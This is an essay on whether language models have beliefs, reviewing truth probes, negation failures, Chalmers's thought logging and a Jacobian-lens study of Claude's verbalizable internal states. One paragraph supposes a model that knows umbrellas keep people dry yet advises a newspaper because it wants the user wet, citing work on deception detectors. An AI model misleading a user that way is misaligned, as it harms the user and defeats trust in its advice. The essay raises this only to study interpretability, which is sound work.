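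A language model may produce sentences that it does not take to be true. If we ask for a speech by someone who thinks the Earth is flat, a good model will write "The Earth is flat." The probabilities it gives to words aren't degrees of belief either, since "flat" is very likely to come after "Flat-earthers believe that the Earth is". Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" a probability of 70 per cent and "Sydney" 30 per cent. If the program picks tokens in proportion to these probabilities, about three users in ten will read that the capital is Sydney. The model was in the same state every time, so it would be odd to say that it believed one thing with some users and something else with others.

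### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for beliefs inside the model. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't be paid if it wins. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number it computes. Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether the model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses these marks to work out what to write. They count such a state as belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

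A state meets the standard of accuracy if what a probe reads from it is mostly true, on subjects where we would expect the model to know the truth. We can train a probe on statements labelled true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and then test how well it sorts new ones. We can't include "Humans have free will", because it has no agreed label. We use this standard because true beliefs should help to explain why the model performs so well.

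In any set of statements that we can label, other properties will correlate with truth, such as being easy to check online or being believed by most Westerners. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell built probes that were impressively accurate on their own statements, none of which contained a negation. Herrmann and Levinstein trained the probes on some negated sentences, then tested them on others, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, so the probes had found something other than truth.

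Coherence requires a model's states to be consistent with one another, as beliefs should be. A probe should give the same reading for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". If it gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1. Its readings should also be consistent for sentences joined by "and" or "or". We can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

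In 2022 Burns and colleagues searched for a model's beliefs by looking for coherence, without labelling any statements as true. The method proved fragile, and Herrmann and Levinstein think this is because too many things are coherent. What most Westerners believe is roughly coherent, and I would add that the events in the Sherlock Holmes stories are too. A probe might find either of these instead of what the model believes.

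To meet the standard of uniformity, a model must represent truth in the same way whatever the subject. We could train a probe on statements about cities and try it on statements about plants. If it still works, we have some reason to trust it on questions that we can't answer ourselves. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for our convenience. They allow that a model that tracked the truth about cities in one way and about plants in another would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth.

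Use requires the model to rely on the state when it produces text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. It recommends the umbrella. We then alter its internal state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the probe reads it as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence it was using that state as a belief. In a simpler test in 2023, Marks and Tegmark asked a model to label statements as true or false while they altered the numbers that seemed to encode truth. But labelling statements is only one of many things a belief should help the model do.

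Another explanation of the advice about the newspaper is that the model still believes that umbrellas keep people dry but wants its user to get wet. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* makes the general point that behaviour alone does not settle both what a system believes and what it wants, because we can often explain the same behaviour by attributing a different belief along with a different goal. We have some independent idea of what dogs like Fido want, but we know much less about what a language model wants, or whether it wants anything.

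| Standard | Test | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Train a probe on labelled statements, then try new ones | Tracking |
| Use | Reverse the state and see whether the model's advice gets worse | Tracking |
| Coherence | Compare readings for rewordings, negations and conjunctions | Something closer to judging |
| Uniformity | Train a probe on one subject, then try it on another | Something closer to judging |

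A dog could have states that meet the first two standards without being able to judge anything. Accuracy without use is not enough for tracking either, since a dog's winter coat is an accurate sign of the season. Coherence requires more, because a state that changes correctly when we add "not" or "and" to a sentence has begun to reflect how sentences are built from parts that can recur in other thoughts. Uniformity comes closer to judging, because judging is taking a proposition to be true, and this attitude is the same whether the proposition is about cities or plants. But a model could meet all four standards without ever considering a question and trying to answer it correctly, so it need not judge in the richer sense that Reiland calls epistemic.

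### Why "not" caused trouble

Marks and Tegmark found evidence that the direction in the model's activity separating true statements from false ones is not uniform even within one subject. For statements about cities, it seemed to change when the statements contained a negation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). They found one direction that carries *v*, which is 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, and another that carries *vn*, where *n* is 1 if the statement is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. Since *v* and *vn* are equal for affirmative statements, training a probe only on those statements doesn't determine which direction it uses. If it uses both equally, it computes *v* + *vn*, which is 2*v* for an affirmative statement but 0 for any negated one, so it can't separate true negated statements from false ones.

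A probe trained on both kinds of statement can pick out *v*. Similarly, Othello-GPT had a simple representation that researchers missed at first because they looked for it with the wrong labels. The choice of training statements may not fully explain the earlier failures, though, since some of those probes were trained on negated sentences.

Results from 2025 are mixed. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues report that not every model has a consistent direction for truth, but that more capable models do better, especially with negation. Their probes, trained on simple statements, also worked on logically more complex ones and on answers to questions. In *LLM Knowledge Is Brittle*, Haller and colleagues changed the form of statements but not their meaning, for example by adding typing errors or rewording them. True and false statements became harder to tell apart inside the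 models as the wording became less like the models' training text.

The second result is more worrying for anyone who wants to attribute beliefs, because a misspelling doesn't change what a sentence means. The result isn't decisive, since a person may also fail to recognise a familiar fact in an unfamiliar form. But when someone understands a badly spelled sentence about Paris, we don't expect the misspellings to weaken her belief. Both studies also test models older than today's best, and if Bao and colleagues are right that consistency improves with capability, newer models may do better.

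### From concepts to propositions

A truth probe gives a reading for a sentence we have already chosen, but it doesn't tell us which propositions the model has in mind when nobody has supplied one. Much other research on models' internal states looks for single concepts, such as a pattern of activity that occurs whenever the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that looking for concepts leaves out what we most need to know.

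Suppose we find that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system. It could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Likewise, "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" use the same concepts. Even when we know the proposition, we need to know the system's attitude to it. Chalmers points out that a system may believe that banks often deny loans to members of some group, or it may have this as a goal. It might also suppose something only to see what would follow.

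He calls the remedy propositional interpretability, which means explaining a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions. Its most ambitious form is thought logging, which would record all the system's relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change over time. For the umbrella, the log might contain "believes that it is raining; has the goal of keeping the user dry; judges that an umbrella would do this". We could then choose between ignorance and malice as explanations of the advice about the newspaper.

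Chalmers also applies the distinction between lasting beliefs and momentary judgments to these systems. He suggests that a neural network's beliefs would be in its weights, which stay fixed while the model runs, and its judgments in the activity that a particular text produces. This sense of judgment requires less than the one we have been using. Othello-GPT's state for F5 is active at a particular time, but that doesn't show that the network can entertain the proposition that the disc on F5 is black.

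He applies the term "generalized propositional attitudes" even to a mouse's map-like representation of places and a thermostat's record that it is 60 degrees, and he thinks this term lets us avoid some disputes about which systems have minds. This broad usage is sensible for predicting what an AI system will do, but it doesn't help us decide whether a language model only tracks things, as a thermostat does, or can also have propositions in mind.

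### Words the model is ready to say

Some of Claude's internal states may be closer to having something in mind. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) examined several versions of Claude, mainly Sonnet 4.5, for states that the model could put into words, whether or not it does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the idea with the example of someone reading. Her brain is also adjusting her posture and breathing, and most of this is inaccessible to her, but she can describe and reason about a plan she is making for where to go shopping.

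To find such states, the researchers measured how small changes to the model's activity affect what it writes later. Let *h* be the list of numbers at some point in a middle layer, and let *h*′ be the list at the final layer, at that point in the text or a later one. They compute a table *J* of how much each number in *h*′ changes when each number in *h* changes slightly, averaged over many positions in a thousand texts:

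*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*

The model has a table *W* that turns its final numbers into a score for each token. Apart from a rescaling step, *WJh* gives the scores for the middle layer's activity. The tokens with the highest scores are the words that this activity would, on average, make the model more likely to produce at some point. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. Averaging over many texts picks out words that the model is generally ready to use, rather than the effect of one particular passage.

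When the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it continues with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the part of the activity that stood for "spider" with the part that stands for "ant", the answer became "6". On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the new concept 70 per cent of the time after such a swap.

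The verbalizable part of the model's activity seems to matter out of proportion to its size. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues used a different method to locate the model's representation of the hidden step, then split it into a verbalizable part and a remainder. The verbalizable part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the representation's variance. Swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. When the researchers held the verbalizable part fixed, so that the remainder could not act through it, swapping the remainder worked in only 6 per cent.

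### Counting characters without thinking of a number

The line-length experiments come closest to our contrast between tracking and entertaining. If a passage has line breaks at a regular width, the model can continue it and break its own lines in about the right places, so something inside it must depend on the current line's length. But no numbers appear in the lens while it does this, and swapping any number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties does not change where it ends the line.

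When Gurnee and colleagues also asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the exchange changed the answer from "46" to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the exchange changed the answer from "F" to "S". They found the same pattern across eleven passages.

In the first task, the model tracks something about the line's length, since its state depends on the length, guides where the model breaks the line, and can presumably be wrong. We might say that the model thinks the line is nearly full, much as Malcolm said that the dog thinks the cat is up the tree, without saying that the model has that thought. The state might be accurate whenever the line is nearly full, so "it thinks the line has 46 characters" may be too exact. In the other two tasks, the model can use the length for whatever the question requires. That looks more like using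 a concept, which we defined partly by its use across many thoughts.

The model can also represent one thing while writing about another. When the researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the lens, although the model wrote only the sentence. When they told it to ignore a topic, the topic appeared less often than when they told it to think about the topic, but more often than when they didn't mention the topic at all. People have a similar difficulty when told not to think of a white bear.

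Finally, the researchers removed the ten most active words at each point, except those the model was about to write. Under the strongest form of this treatment, the model could answer almost no questions with a hidden step, and it did much worse at trivia when it had to supply the answers itself. It could still judge whether a review was positive, and it did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions. So a correct answer alone does not show whether the model relied on the more accessible kind of state.

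### A list of words is not yet a proposition

These results support a distinction between two kinds of state inside the model, though not quite the one between tracking a content and entertaining a proposition. If the lens gives us a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can't tell whether the model has in mind that spiders have eight legs or is wondering whether they do. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the words may have some connecting structure that the lens can't show. Chalmers's example of *kill* and *humans* raises the same problem. At most, the lens shows that the model has some concepts in mind, but entertaining a proposition requires putting them together.

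A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal activity. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to, and it could still spot an inserted French sentence. The lens had shown "Spanish" in all these tasks, including those where the replacement made no difference. So we need to intervene, as Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires, to learn whether the model uses a word that the lens lists.

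The lens has other limits. It covers only concepts named by a single token, so it shows "prompt injection" (a way of smuggling instructions to a model) as two separate words. Some readings make no sense. Exchanges also fail often. When the researchers tried the same exchange with sixteen kinds of question, such as a country's capital, language or continent, it produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the exchange's strength.

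Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the finding. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) consider how closely it matches a theory of the human brain that Dehaene and Naccache helped develop. On this theory, we become conscious of something when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once through a "global workspace". About 25 words are typically active in the model at a time, compared with the three or four items usually ascribed to human working memory, but many of them overlap in meaning and may amount to only a few ideas. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and we can ask what it believes without settling that question.

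Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, writing in the same collection, raise a more relevant doubt. They accept that some of the model's states are available for reasoning and report, but treat whether those states form a unified stream as a separate question. States useful for arithmetic and states useful for stories might each be accessible by different routes and have little influence on each other. This matters for entertaining propositions because someone who reasons from two premises has to bring them together. Arithmetic provides some evidence that the model does this, though it is a narrow example. When the model works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers.

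Neel Nanda, another contributor to the collection, repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model that anyone can download, and finds the central claim convincing. He also considers a simpler explanation of the swaps. "France" and "Paris" might share an element of Frenchness, so swapping "France" for another country would already change part of the answer. If so, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work equally well in the same layers. In Claude, swapping the hidden step took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. On some of Nanda's questions for Qwen, however, the two worked about equally well.

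### Whether to call any of it belief

Some philosophers think we can settle whether language models have beliefs without any of these experiments. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever start from ordinary observations, for example that ChatGPT answered a question or suggested a restaurant. They then draw the inferences we accept for people. If someone answers our question, that is evidence that she knows the answer, and if she knows it, she believes it. They object to the reply that ChatGPT is "just" a program that predicts words, because a low-level description of a system doesn't rule out a higher-level one.

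Cappelen and Dever are right about that reply, but I am less sure that answering a question shows knowledge of the answer. A railway timetable answers the question of when the last train leaves without knowing anything. They could say that ChatGPT answers in a much fuller sense, since it can explain itself and respond to objections, but Block's machine could do that too, for an hour. Their inference is better as a starting point that we may later have to give up than as a proof, and the model that answers "Sydney" to three users in ten shows why.

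In *Talking about Large Language Models* (2022), which is often cited against attributing beliefs to language models, Murray Shanahan writes that a bare language model "doesn't 'really' know anything" because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein object that this confuses what engineers trained the system to do with how it does it. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and people came to track the truth about some things because this helped them do so. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text.

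Shanahan's position was more qualified than that sentence suggests. He was concerned with the bare model, and thought that talk of belief would be more appropriate for a larger system that could check its output against the world. In a short 2024 note, he denied meaning to reduce language models to mere mechanisms and explained that he was interested in how we use words such as "believes". This seems to clarify his view rather than change it. In 2023, he and two colleagues had also suggested that we think of a chatbot as playing a character, so that what it writes need not express any belief of its own.

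The Jacobian lens offers some support for that suggestion, though perhaps not in the way Shanahan intended. When Claude plays a character other than its usual one, the lens shows words such as "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues began its answer for it with an option it disfavoured, the lens showed "BUT", although the model went on to write as if it agreed. In these cases, the model's internal states differ depending on whether it is playing a part or speaking for itself. This would be hard to explain if every sentence it produced had the same standing.

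In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini avoid some of these problems by considering language agents, which are programs built around a language model. The program stores observations, plans and goals as English sentences and gives the relevant ones back to the model when the agent has to act. If an agent has stored "The party starts at five", we can find that sentence without a probe, change "five" to "seven", and see whether the agent arrives later and tells its friends the new time. If it does both, the stored sentence works as a premise, as Cummins required. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents of this kind have beliefs according to most of the main theories, including those that require inner representations and those that require only suitable dispositions.

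I find this more persuasive than an argument from answers alone, because the same sentence guides several kinds of action and we can alter it. However, the agent depends on the language model to interpret the stored sentence. If rewording "The party starts at five" as "Guests should come from five o'clock" made the agent miss the party, we would doubt that it had believed anything about when the party started.

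Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and Street (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two arguments that language models have no mental states. One points to failures, such as a model that solves a problem but not a trivial variation on it. The other explains the model's behaviour by its training, so we no longer need beliefs to explain it. They conclude that neither argument rules out mental states altogether. On their view, our ordinary practice gives us some reason to attribute beliefs and desires to language models, if we understand these in undemanding terms, but attributing consciousness requires more caution.

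Their conclusion fits the evidence from probes fairly well. Failures with negations and misspellings show that a particular state was not a belief about Paris, or that the belief was less general than we thought. They don't show that the model has no beliefs, just as Fido's failure to notice a plastic bone doesn't show that he has none. But even with an undemanding notion of belief, we still need a way to describe a model whose states conflict. After the researchers have replaced "Spanish" with "French", "it believes the passage is in French" correctly predicts which author the model will name, but wrongly predicts which language it will write in next.
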